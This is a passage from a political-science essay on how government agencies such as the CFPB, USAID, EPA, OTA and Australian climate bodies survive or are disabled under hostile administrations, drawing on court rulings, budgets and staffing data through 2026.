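The Clean Energy Finance Corporation had much stronger legal protection. It was a public lender to renewable energy and energy efficiency projects, and its 2012 act provided A$10 billion in five yearly instalments, so it did not need a new vote each year. The Coalition's bill to abolish it passed the House, but the Senate rejected it in December 2013 and again in June 2014, and the corporation kept lending. Ministers still had the power to set its investment mandate, and in 2015 they used it to steer the corporation away from wind farms and rooftop solar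 panels. They relaxed the instruction after Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister.

The Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, also outlasted a bill to abolish it. But it lost influence, and several members left, including its chair, Bernie Fraser, who resigned in 2015. Because its statute had kept it in existence, Labor could use it again after returning to power nine years after losing office. The Climate Change Act of 2022 gave the authority a formal role in advising on national targets.

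The carbon price also had a statute, but the Senate voted 39 to 32 to repeal it on 17 July 2014. The outcomes differed mainly because of the Palmer United Party, a new party whose senators had taken their seats that month. Its leader, Clive Palmer, supported repealing the carbon price but had promised to keep the lender and the authority. Abbott had also campaigned against the price as a tax on household bills, whereas few voters felt any direct cost from a public lender.

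The Australian cases fit Lewis's statistics on creation by statute, but they also support his objection. A statute meant that the government needed the Senate's consent to abolish a body, so the body was protected only as long as enough senators refused.

### USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed most American civilian foreign aid. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and an act of 1998 recognised it as an agency within the executive branch, an early case of codification. The act also led to the transfer of two other foreign-policy agencies, the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, into the State Department in 1999. USAID survived what Lewis describes as significant efforts to eliminate it in 2001.

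In 2025 the administration dismantled the agency before asking Congress to change the law. On 20 January President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Within two weeks officials had closed the headquarters to staff, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had become acting administrator. The administration then put most employees on leave. In March Rubio announced that the administration was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the remainder on 1 July 2025, while the 1998 act was still in force.

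Aid organisations sued, with mixed results. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order requiring the government to pay for work they had already done. In late August Trump proposed to cancel about $4.9 billion in unspent foreign aid, so late that much of the money would expire before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a proposal. A district judge ordered the government to spend the money that Congress had appropriated, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion of the money. The majority thought that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred private groups from bringing such a suit, though it called this a preliminary view. In July Congress had cancelled about $8 billion in other foreign aid at Trump's request, by simple majority.

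The transfer meets Lewis's test for termination, because the name, the location and most of the functions changed. As of late 2026, USAID has no working organisation of its own, and the State Department runs what remains of its programmes. The 1998 act named the agency without giving it independent leaders or money. Opponents within the executive branch could therefore remove its staff and contracts, and most were gone by the time courts considered the larger legal questions.

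### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress gave much stronger protection to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. Each year the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must fund the bureau with the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a limit. The law also gave the director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for specified reasons. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction on dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

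In February 2025 Trump dismissed the director and made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head. Vought told employees to stop most work, and in April the bureau tried to dismiss around 1,500 of its 1,700 staff.

The employees' union argued that this amounted to closing an agency that only Congress could close. Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the dismissals, but on 15 August 2025 two of three appeal judges overturned her order. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), they concluded that the union had wrongly combined separate decisions into a single alleged plan to shut the bureau. They also thought that there was no final decision for a court to review and that employment disputes belonged in the civil-service process (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*, 2026). On that view, a government can dismantle an agency step by step without making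 any decision that someone can challenge as a closure.

In December 2025 the full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case. That ruling would have let Vought dismiss up to 90% of staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025). The government later asked for permission to carry out a revised plan. In June 2026 the court sent the plan to Jackson for review but kept the appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). The court also left the ban on mass dismissals in force, as American Banker reported in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

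Congress and Vought also reduced the bureau's funding. In July 2025 the Republican budget act cut the bureau's funding limit nearly in half, as the public radio station WBHM noted in *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. Republicans passed the act through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. They had first proposed a limit of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this did not qualify for reconciliation.

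In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, found another way to cut off the bureau's money. The bureau is funded from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the office interpreted as profit after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was making a loss, so under this interpretation it had nothing to transfer, and Vought declined to ask for more.

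Three district judges have since rejected that reading and held that "earnings" means revenue before expenses (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). After Jackson's ruling of 30 December 2025, the bureau requested and received $145 million (Law360, coverage of *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*). On 25 September 2026, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled that the acting director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs, and that refusing to do so violated the separation of powers and the law on agency decisions. The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes her ruling as the first constitutional one in the dispute.

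The CFPB has had temporary leadership throughout. Mark Paoletta replaced Vought as acting director on 1 August 2026. The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September and sent it to the full Senate, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). An acting head does not need the Senate's approval, so a president can use the position to put a critic of the agency in charge.

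In late 2026 the bureau therefore has a statute, money and staff, but it does little of its former work. A court order that protects jobs does not oblige its leaders to bring cases. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the bureau began one public enforcement action, ended 16 existing orders against companies and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to its own report to Congress, as summarised in *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory Priorities* (National Law Review, 2026). It has been repurposed as well as partly disabled, and now gives priority to cases with identifiable victims and to complaints that banks have closed accounts for political reasons.

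Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes other public authorities and private lawyers taking up cases that the bureau has dropped. Ballard Spahr is a law firm that advises the financial industry, so it has a commercial interest in warning clients about new lawsuits. But the District of Columbia Bar has offered lawyers a course on such claims, which is evidence that other lawyers also see an opportunity.

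### Mass layoffs and dismissed commissioners

Court rulings on other agencies show which kinds of statutory protection still restrain a president. In February 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to plan large staff cuts. Judge Susan Illston in California blocked the programme, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in July. The justices thought Trump's order was probably lawful, but did not decide whether any particular agency's plan was. A week later they let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 employees while a lawsuit over the cuts continued.

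Illston returned to the individual plans in September 2026, in the same lawsuit. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security had told its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to plan for a 50% staffing cut, a figure that Illston wrote appeared "as if pulled from thin air". She ruled the plan unlawful, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026). After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress had given staffing decisions to FEMA and barred the department from substantially reducing the agency's functions.

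FEMA's statute helped because Congress had anticipated this kind of interference and prohibited it in specific words, much as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would recommend. The department never fully carried out the plan, but by the time of the ruling FEMA had lost thousands of employees and rehired some of them. Illston did not order a specific remedy and told the two sides to discuss one.

Fixed terms and party limits have offered less protection. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, had generally allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing members of independent commissions over policy. In 2025 Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions anyway. In May the Supreme Court allowed him to keep members of two labour boards out of office while their cases continued. In September it allowed him to do the same with Rebecca Slaughter of the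 Federal Trade Commission, and agreed to consider whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

Those were interim orders, but they had immediate effects. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and it lacked them for most of 2025. A limit on members from one party does not prevent such a shortage, because it restricts whom the president may appoint but does not force him to fill the other seats. Even under the old rules, fixed terms only delayed presidential control. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents gained control of the labor board through appointments in about two years on average.

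### How far the older statistics still apply

The finding that statutes reduce the risk of termination still holds up fairly well. Australia's Climate Commission had no statute and closed within a day, while the CFPB still exists after almost two years under hostile leadership. USAID is the main exception, but an executive order created it. It would probably count as an executive creation in Lewis's data, where only agencies that had statutory protection from the start are classed as protected.

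In one respect, a statute should protect an agency better now than it did in the period Lewis studied. For most of the years from 1945 to 1984, presidents could send Congress a plan to abolish or merge agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress stopped it. Some agencies in the data could therefore end without Congress voting to close them. The arrangement lapsed after the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of congressional veto in 1983, and a president who wants to abolish a statutory agency today needs a new law.

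Lewis's estimates for fixed terms and party limits are a poorer guide because they come from decades when presidents generally accepted that they could not dismiss commissioners at will. Independent funding has held up better, since the bureau got its money after going to court. But it did not prevent a cut in the funding limit or a new legal argument for requesting no money.

All these statistics are less useful because an agency can be disabled without being abolished. Lewis would record the CFPB as a survivor in 2026, just as he would have in 2024, when it was bringing far more cases. The events of 2025 and 2026 show that a determined administration can disable several agencies at once. For a statutory body under a hostile president, the older figures are therefore much better estimates of whether it will still exist than of whether it will be able to do its job.

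Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Ballard Spahr, so unified government ends in January 2027. That alone should reduce the risk of termination by more than a third, based on the estimates in Lewis's 2004 article, or by about half, based on those in his earlier one. A Democratic Congress can refuse to abolish the CFPB or cut its funding further, but Trump can veto a bill that restores the old funding limit, and his appointees will still decide which cases the bureau brings.

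## Legal duties and outside supporters: the Environmental Protection Agency

President Nixon created the EPA in 1970 without a founding statute, through a reorganisation plan that needed no vote in Congress. Lewis's statistics would put such an agency at greater risk than one created by Congress, and USAID shows how badly an agency created by the executive can fare. But the EPA outlasted two administrations that set out to shrink it, and it still exists under a third. Congress gave the EPA's Administrator duties that outsiders can enforce in court, and many states, companies and professionals came to depend on the agency's work.

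### From a reorganisation plan to enforceable duties

Nixon complained to Congress on 9 July 1970 that the government's environmental work had grown up piecemeal (EPA, *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, 1970). He assembled the new agency from parts of three departments and several smaller bodies, according to the EPA's own history, *An Agency For The Environment*. Its air pollution staff came from the health department and its water pollution staff from the Interior Department. The reorganization plan took effect on 2 December (govinfo, *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, 1970).

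The plan moved existing powers into one agency but could not add new ones. Congress added them four weeks later with the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. The Administrator had 30 days to propose national limits for the most common air pollutants and another 90 days to make them final. Each state then had nine months to submit a plan for meeting them. The Clean Water Act of 1972, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto, required a permit for every factory or sewage works that discharged waste into the nation's waters, and set deadlines for treating the waste.

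Both acts also allow citizen suits, in which private parties enforce the law themselves. Under the Clean Air Act, anyone may sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit, or sue the Administrator for failing to perform a duty the act makes mandatory. The court can make the losing side pay the legal costs, so even a small organisation can afford to bring a strong case. These provisions, which a Democratic Congress wrote for an agency under a Republican president, are a good example of the detailed statutes that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described.

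These laws made the EPA harder to abolish, because they assign hundreds of tasks to its Administrator. In 2017 a Republican congressman introduced a one-sentence bill to terminate the agency at the end of 2018. It did not say who would issue permits or set pollution limits afterwards, and it never came to a vote. In 1984 Congress had also removed any legal doubt about the agency's origin by ratifying all earlier reorganisation plans by statute.

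### How outsiders force the agency to act

A law that says the Administrator "may" regulate a pollutant gives outsiders little to enforce. If it says that the Administrator "shall" act by a certain date, they can proceed as follows:

1. The date passes and the agency has not acted.
2. A state, company or environmental group gives the agency 60 days' notice that it intends to sue. The agency can avoid a trial by agreeing to a timetable.
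3. If it does not, the challenger files a lawsuit and shows that the delay harms it or its members.
4. The judge decides whether the duty exists and whether the agency has missed the date. A new government's dislike of the policy is no defence.
5. The court sets a new deadline. Officials who ignore it risk being held in contempt.
6. The agency publishes its decision. Anyone it affects can then ask an appeals court to overturn it, if it conflicts with the statute or the agency has not justified it adequately.

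At the fifth step, the court can order the agency to make a decision but usually cannot choose what the agency decides. The sixth step matters because it stops an unwilling agency from meeting the deadline with a rule that ignores the law.

One legal duty sometimes triggers another. In the 1970s the EPA accepted that lead in the air was harmful, but it wanted to address this by reducing lead in petrol. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency had to put lead on its list of air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires a national limit for every pollutant on that list, so the EPA issued one for lead in 1978.

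The largest case began in 1999, when environmental groups petitioned the agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It also rejected the agency's reasons for refusing as not based on science, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

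That process took ten years and ended only after a president who wanted to regulate took office. Others have taken longer. In 2020 a federal court ordered the EPA to write overdue rules on toxic emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. The EPA issued the rules in July 2024, and in November 2025 President Trump exempted the plants from them for two years. *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* (Dreid, 2026) reports a case over incinerator standards that two environmental groups say the agency has refused to set for 25 years.

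Courts also sometimes pause cases when a new administration wants to reconsider a rule, as the D.C. Circuit did in April 2025 in *United States Steel Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) and dozens of related cases. A legal duty is therefore most useful to supporters who can pay lawyers for many years.

### Anne Gorsuch, 1981–1983

President Reagan's first EPA Administrator was Anne Gorsuch, a lawyer and former Colorado legislator who thought the agency regulated too much. According to the EPA's table of its budgets and workforce since 1970, staff fell by 17% between 1980 and 1983, from 13,078 to 10,832, and the budget fell from $4.67 billion to $3.69 billion. The staff figures are the better guide because the budget includes grants for building sewage works, and those grants vary enormously. Between 1976 and 1978, the budget grew sevenfold while the workforce grew by about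 a quarter.

Gorsuch also broke up the agency's enforcement office. The number of civil cases the EPA sent to the Justice Department fell by roughly half between 1980 and 1982.

Gorsuch's downfall came from Superfund, a programme Congress had created weeks before Reagan took office to pay for cleaning up toxic waste sites. House committees suspected that officials were making lenient deals with polluters and timing clean-up grants to help Republican candidates. On Reagan's instructions, Gorsuch withheld documents from the committees. The House, where Democrats had a majority, held her in contempt in December 1982, and she resigned in March 1983. Rita Lavelle, who had run the programme, later went to prison for lying to Congress.

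Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first Administrator, whom the Senate confirmed unanimously. The agency's workforce began to grow again in 1984 and passed its 1980 level in 1987.

Lawsuits played a smaller part in this recovery than Congress and the press did. But the episode led Congress to impose stronger duties on the agency. Its 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law included provisions, soon called "hammers", that would automatically ban putting the untreated waste in landfills if the EPA missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards. This gave waste companies and manufacturers their own reason to want the rules finished on time.

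### The cuts Congress refused, 2017–2021

In its first full budget, for 2018, the Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's funding by some 31%, to about $5.7 billion, and its staff by more than 3,000. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so the proposal had better prospects than Reagan's cuts. Congress instead gave the agency $8.82 billion, up from $8.06 billion in 2017. The administration proposed deep cuts again in each of the next three years, but the budget reached $9.24 billion by 2021.

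How the EPA spends its money probably explains most of this. About half of its budget goes to grants for states and tribes, much of it for drinking water and sewage systems. A senator who votes to cut the agency by a third is therefore also voting to cut water projects in their own state.

Staff had less protection. The agency's workforce ceiling fell from 15,408 in 2017 to 14,172 the next year and stayed there until 2020. The ceiling is a target, and the EPA's table gives no actual staff numbers after 2016, so these figures don't show how many people left.

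The administration had more success changing the agency's mission. Its first EPA Administrator, Scott Pruitt, had repeatedly sued the agency as attorney general of Oklahoma. He and his successor, Andrew Wheeler, set out to repeal or weaken dozens of rules, but they lost many of the resulting lawsuits. In July 2017, for example, an appeals court ruled that Pruitt could not suspend limits on methane from new oil and gas wells while he reconsidered them.

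### Staff, science and climate rules, 2025–2026

The second Trump administration asked for much deeper cuts. For 2026, the EPA (2025) requested $4.16 billion, 54% less than the year before. Congress again refused and provided $8.82 billion, a 3.5% cut. The administration then asked for $4.20 billion for 2027. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) proposes taking most of the saving from grants to states and tribes, which would fall from $4.41 billion to $748 million.

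This time the administration reduced the staff without waiting for a smaller budget. In July 2025, days after the Supreme Court allowed the administration's wider layoffs to proceed, the EPA (2025) announced that its workforce would fall from 16,155 in January to 12,448. PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* put the reduction at nearly 23%. The planned workforce for 2026 is the smallest since 1984.

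In the same announcement, the agency eliminated the Office of Research and Development, its separate science branch. The office had roughly 1,500 employees, according to E&E News' *EPA announces layoffs*. The agency moved some of its scientists to the offices that write air, water and chemical rules, and created a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions.

The EPA's budget tables show that an appropriation may do little to keep people in their jobs. The agency's science and technology account rose slightly, from $722 million in 2025 to $744 million in 2026, while the staff paid from it fell from 2,042 to a planned 1,174. Transfers to other offices explain part of the drop, but the agency's total staff also fell.

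The new science office is part of the Administrator's own office (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Its head, Teresa Booeshaghi, rejects the idea that the EPA has stopped doing science. In an interview with the conservative news site Townhall (*Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency*, 2026), she listed research on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Research continues, but it is now closer to political appointees, and Lewis's argument about an office's location suggests that this will affect which questions the office studies.

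In February 2026 the agency repealed the endangerment finding and every federal greenhouse gas limit for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not cover pollutants whose effects are global rather than local. If the Supreme Court agrees, no later administration could regulate greenhouse gases under the act unless Congress changed it. The repeal is an attempt to remove the agency's duty to regulate these gases, which an ordinary repeal would leave for the next government to carry out.

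Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day the repeal was published. A month later, 24 states, ten cities, five counties and others sued too, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Some challengers also petitioned the agency to reconsider. They argued that it had relied on modelling and analysis that the public had no chance to comment on, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

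On 5 October 2026 the appeals court rejected a request to suspend the repeal from 18 young people who had brought a separate case. The judges did not decide whether the repeal was lawful and had yet to schedule the main arguments, according to *Venner v. EPA*, a page by Our Children's Trust, which represents the young people. A lawyer for another challenger said the litigation would take a few years (Nilsen 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). In the meantime, the federal limits no longer apply.

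Other lawsuits have gone better for the agency's supporters. A court upheld the stricter national soot limit that the EPA set in 2024, even though the agency had stopped defending it, Earthjustice reports in *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*. The full appeals court for the District of Columbia also upheld an order that barred the agency from cancelling grants for clean-energy lending. But it then suspended the ruling so that the EPA could appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Mealey's *En Banc D.C. Circuit Stays Mandate Of Split Ruling* (2026).

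Congress has protected the EPA's budget better than its rules. Marc Boom, a former EPA adviser, said in Between The Lines' *Post Election, Can Democrats Restore EPA Regulations Decimated by Trump-GOP?* that the Republican majority had overturned pollution rules, postponed a charge on methane and withdrawn money for monitoring and enforcement.

The table scores each period on the five measures of survival.

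| Measure | 1981–1983 | 2017–2021 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Survived | Survived | Survived, without its research office |
| Money and staff | Weakened: staff down 17% | Mostly survived: budget up 15%, staff ceiling down 7% | Budget survived; staff down by about a fifth |
| Mission | Weakened until Ruckelshaus returned | Weakened | Partly repurposed: no greenhouse gas limits for vehicles |
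| Published output | Weakened: far fewer enforcement cases | Mostly survived: courts blocked many repeals | Weakened: repeals and exemptions |
| Continuation elsewhere | Little: federal grants to states were also under pressure | Some, through state rules | Some, through state rules and private lawsuits |

The EPA continued to exist legally through all three periods, so they would look the same in Lewis's data. By the other measures, the agency has suffered the most damage in the latest period, and the courts have not yet ruled on the largest part of that damage.

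### Why firms, states and professions defend a reform

Legal duties need someone to enforce them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after they became law to see how they gain defenders. He found that passing a reform does much less to secure its future than its supporters assume. A reform lasts if it changes what organised groups want, because they have spent money or built businesses on the assumption that it will continue. Political scientists call this effect policy feedback.

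Two of his cases show the difference. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers reorganised their routes, new companies entered the market, and soon few of them wanted to restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended many tax breaks in return for lower rates. Its benefits were spread thinly across millions of taxpayers, who had little reason to organise, while the groups that had lost tax breaks kept lobbying to get them back. Congress later restored many of the breaks.

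The EPA has several groups of the first kind. States employ thousands of people to run federal pollution programmes, partly with federal money. Engineers, consultants and lawyers have built careers on environmental rules. Boom's organisation, the Environmental Protection Network, consists largely of former EPA staff and has 800 expert volunteers.

Some regulated companies defend the rules too. In 2018 electric utilities asked the EPA to keep its limits on mercury from power stations because they had already spent more than $18 billion complying. In 2020 the agency withdrew the legal justification for the limits but kept the limits in place. In 2026 the Zero Emission Transportation Association, a trade group for the electric vehicle industry, sued over the repeal of the endangerment finding.

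Nilsen reports that even the American Petroleum Institute and other large industry groups had not fought to end the finding, because they feared that differing state laws and many lawsuits would replace federal regulation. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who advised the Obama White House on climate, told her that industry probably wants "a weak EPA with weak regulation". Industry groups like these may help preserve an agency, but they may not object if it stops enforcing its rules.

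### The noise office

Few people defended the legal duties behind the EPA's noise programme. The Noise Control Act of 1972 required the Administrator to identify major sources of noise and set limits for new products such as trucks and air compressors. Like the Clean Air Act, it imposed firm duties and allowed citizen suits. The agency's Office of Noise Abatement and Control did this work, and from 1978 the agency also helped states and cities set up their own programmes.

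In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to end the office's funding. Congress agreed, and the office closed in 1982. Congress never repealed the act, so the Administrator still has the duties on paper, and states and cities still cannot set their own noise limits for new products that the EPA has already regulated. The programme lost its money, staff and output but kept its legal existence and official mission. Many local programmes also shrank or closed without federal help.

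The same administration tried to weaken the air programme in the same years, under a statute with similar duties, and did far less lasting damage. Outside support most likely explains the difference. Large environmental groups cared more about air, water and toxic waste than about noise. Federal help for local noise programmes was only three years old, so few officials depended on it, and product makers had no reason to ask for more regulation. A group called Quiet Communities sued the EPA over its neglected noise duties, but not until 2023.

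Noise also differs from air pollution in ways unrelated to organised support. It causes fewer deaths, and many people regard it as a local nuisance. The noise office was small, which made it easy to close in one budget.

### Is the EPA a misleading precedent?

The EPA may appear in discussions like this one only because it survived. It also started with a level of public and political support that few new institutions can count on. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the Senate unanimously passed its version of the Clean Air Act that September.

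The first part of the objection is correct about survival rates, which cannot be estimated from one long-lived agency. That is why Lewis and others counted hundreds. But the EPA's own programmes can be compared with one another, because they shared a parent agency and faced the same hostile government. The noise office had enforceable duties but few defenders, and it lost its funding. The research office had many defenders among scientists, but outsiders had no comparable deadline or citizen suit they could use to keep it open, and the Administrator closed it. The air and water programmes had both kinds of protection and have kept working through all three periods, though with fewer staff and weaker rules. The loss of two offices does not prove that a programme needs both, but it does show that belonging to a popular agency was not enough to save them.

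The mass environmental movement is harder to discount. It helped produce the large majorities that wrote the EPA's duties into law, and its members' donations still pay for many of the lawsuits. The movement's support also lasted because people can see and smell pollution where they live. The AI safety institutes of 2023 had no comparable public following, and the law gave them no duties that outsiders could enforce in court.

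## Loss of funding: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 by ending its yearly funding. The office had a founding statute, a bipartisan board and a good reputation among the legislators who knew its work. But unlike the EPA, it paid no grants to states, issued no permits and had no legal deadlines that outsiders could enforce in court.

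### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s members of Congress voted on large scientific programmes they knew little about. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the same scientists who would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Some members objected to a new office because Congress already had staff who could do the job more cheaply, either at the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, or at Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

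The Technology Assessment Act of October 1972 required the new office to give Congress early notice of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its governing board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers.

Most Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studies began with a joint request from a committee's chairman and its senior minority member. OTA's board decided whether the study could go ahead. Staff then consulted outside experts and interested groups, usually for one to two years, and the board reviewed the report before its release. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) describes this procedure. Reports set out several policy options and their likely consequences, but OTA could not recommend any of them.

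OTA produced 755 reports. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it reissued a 1975 study of tanker safety. Both sides quoted its work in debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement and Oregon's health programme for the poor. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, reports that OTA had 190 employees in 1995 and a budget of about $22 million, less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The staff figure probably includes contractors, because Congress capped permanent staff at 143.

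### From the election to the closure

In November 1994 Republicans won the Senate and their first House majority in forty years. They had promised to start spending cuts with Congress itself, including a one-third cut in House committee staff. Their leaders soon sought to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. In December, before the new Congress met, Senate Republicans voted to recommend eliminating OTA. Connie Mack of Florida, who had co-written the recommendation, then became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that drafts Congress's budget.

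| Date in 1995 | Body | Decision on OTA | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | House spending subcommittee | Eliminate it | |
| 21 June | House | Change the rescue plan to a smaller office inside the Library of Congress | 228–201 |
| 21 June | House | Reject the changed rescue plan | 213–214 |
| 22 June | House | Repeat the vote and adopt the plan | 220–204 |
| 18 July | Senate Appropriations Committee | Eliminate it | |
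| 20 July | Senate | Set aside a similar rescue plan | 54–45 |
| 27 July | House and Senate negotiators | Eliminate it | |

Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed the House plan to save OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who was in line to chair OTA's board, rewrote it to provide $15 million and move the office into the Library of Congress's Congressional Research Service. The plan lost by one vote, and Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that there was an uproar on the House floor and that the leaders agreed to hold the vote again.

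Before the repeat vote, the subcommittee's chairman, Ron Packard, told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the plan. The vote list in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that about 30 Republicans supported it anyway.

House leaders had made it harder to save OTA by requiring any amendment to take its money from elsewhere in the bill, although the bill was $26 million below its spending limit. Houghton took $16.5 million from the Library of Congress and promised to restore it later. The Librarian of Congress apparently did not trust the promise and began advising members to oppose the amendment. The Senate plan, by Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, would have taken about $7 million from GAO, as Mack pointed out in debate (Congressional Record, 1995). OTA's supporters therefore had to seek money from agencies that might otherwise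 have been its allies.

Hollings's plan had Republican co-sponsors, including Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, but Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, joined Mack in the motion that defeated it. The negotiators who settled the final bill came mainly from the two spending subcommittees. AIP calculated in *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) that all but one of the likely Republican negotiators had voted against saving the office. Once the negotiators had dropped the office, members could only accept or reject the whole bill.

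OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after finishing a record 61 reports in its last year. Four days later President Clinton vetoed the bill because he objected to Congress settling its own budget before those of other agencies. In November he signed an identical bill, which included money to wind up the office. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for a board, a director and an advisory council, but these posts have been vacant for three decades.

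Lewis's estimates suggest that OTA should have lasted longer than it did, because it was established by statute, its director had a term of up to six years, and its board was evenly divided between the parties. These protections made it hard for either party to control the office, but they did not secure its funding.

### Why Congress chose this agency

Opponents of OTA mostly argued that it duplicated other bodies. Packard praised its staff but said that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. The Senate Appropriations Committee also wanted to close OTA, but its report on the bill undermined this argument. The committee rejected the House plan to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service because the two worked so differently that a merger would harm the service. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002,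 which also suggests that other agencies could not simply take over OTA's work.

The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. Its reports often took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that some appeared after Congress had made its decision. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened but added that researchers could give committees interim reports or testify before a study was finished.

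But these complaints dated back to at least 1979, when Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat who oversaw OTA's budget, passed on colleagues' objections that its studies duplicated other work and gathered dust in a warehouse. Congress kept funding the office for another 16 years, so the complaints alone cannot explain why it closed in 1995.

Some Republicans also believed OTA was biased. In 1984 it published a study in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, doubted whether President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative could protect the country from nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and said the study disclosed sensitive information. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director, John Gibbons, praised the study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse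 Helms was still attacking OTA's work on the subject in 1988.

There is less evidence that this dispute led to the closure. At a hearing in May 1995, Mack praised OTA's work and said of the suspicion that he found fault with it, "that is not where I am coming from", according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but several prominent Republicans defended the office, and even Heritage had written in 1984 that it performed an important function. Suspicion of bias may have mattered more afterwards. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2004) called it the main reason for Republican opposition to reviving OTA.

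Savings alone cannot explain the decision either. Congress planned to cut $68 million from GAO in the first year, about three times OTA's entire budget, and GAO survived. Houghton's plan would have cut OTA's budget by about $7 million, so the dispute was over the remaining $15 million, in a bill worth more than $2 billion.

In its final annual report, OTA argued that it had become a symbol. By closing it, the leadership could show that it had eliminated a whole agency within Congress, and keeping a smaller office inside the Library of Congress would not have shown this as well. OTA had reason to prefer this explanation, which implied that nothing was wrong with its work. But *Congressional Quarterly*, a magazine that covers Congress, had reached a similar conclusion in February 1995: "OTA has no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill."

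### Bimber on neutrality

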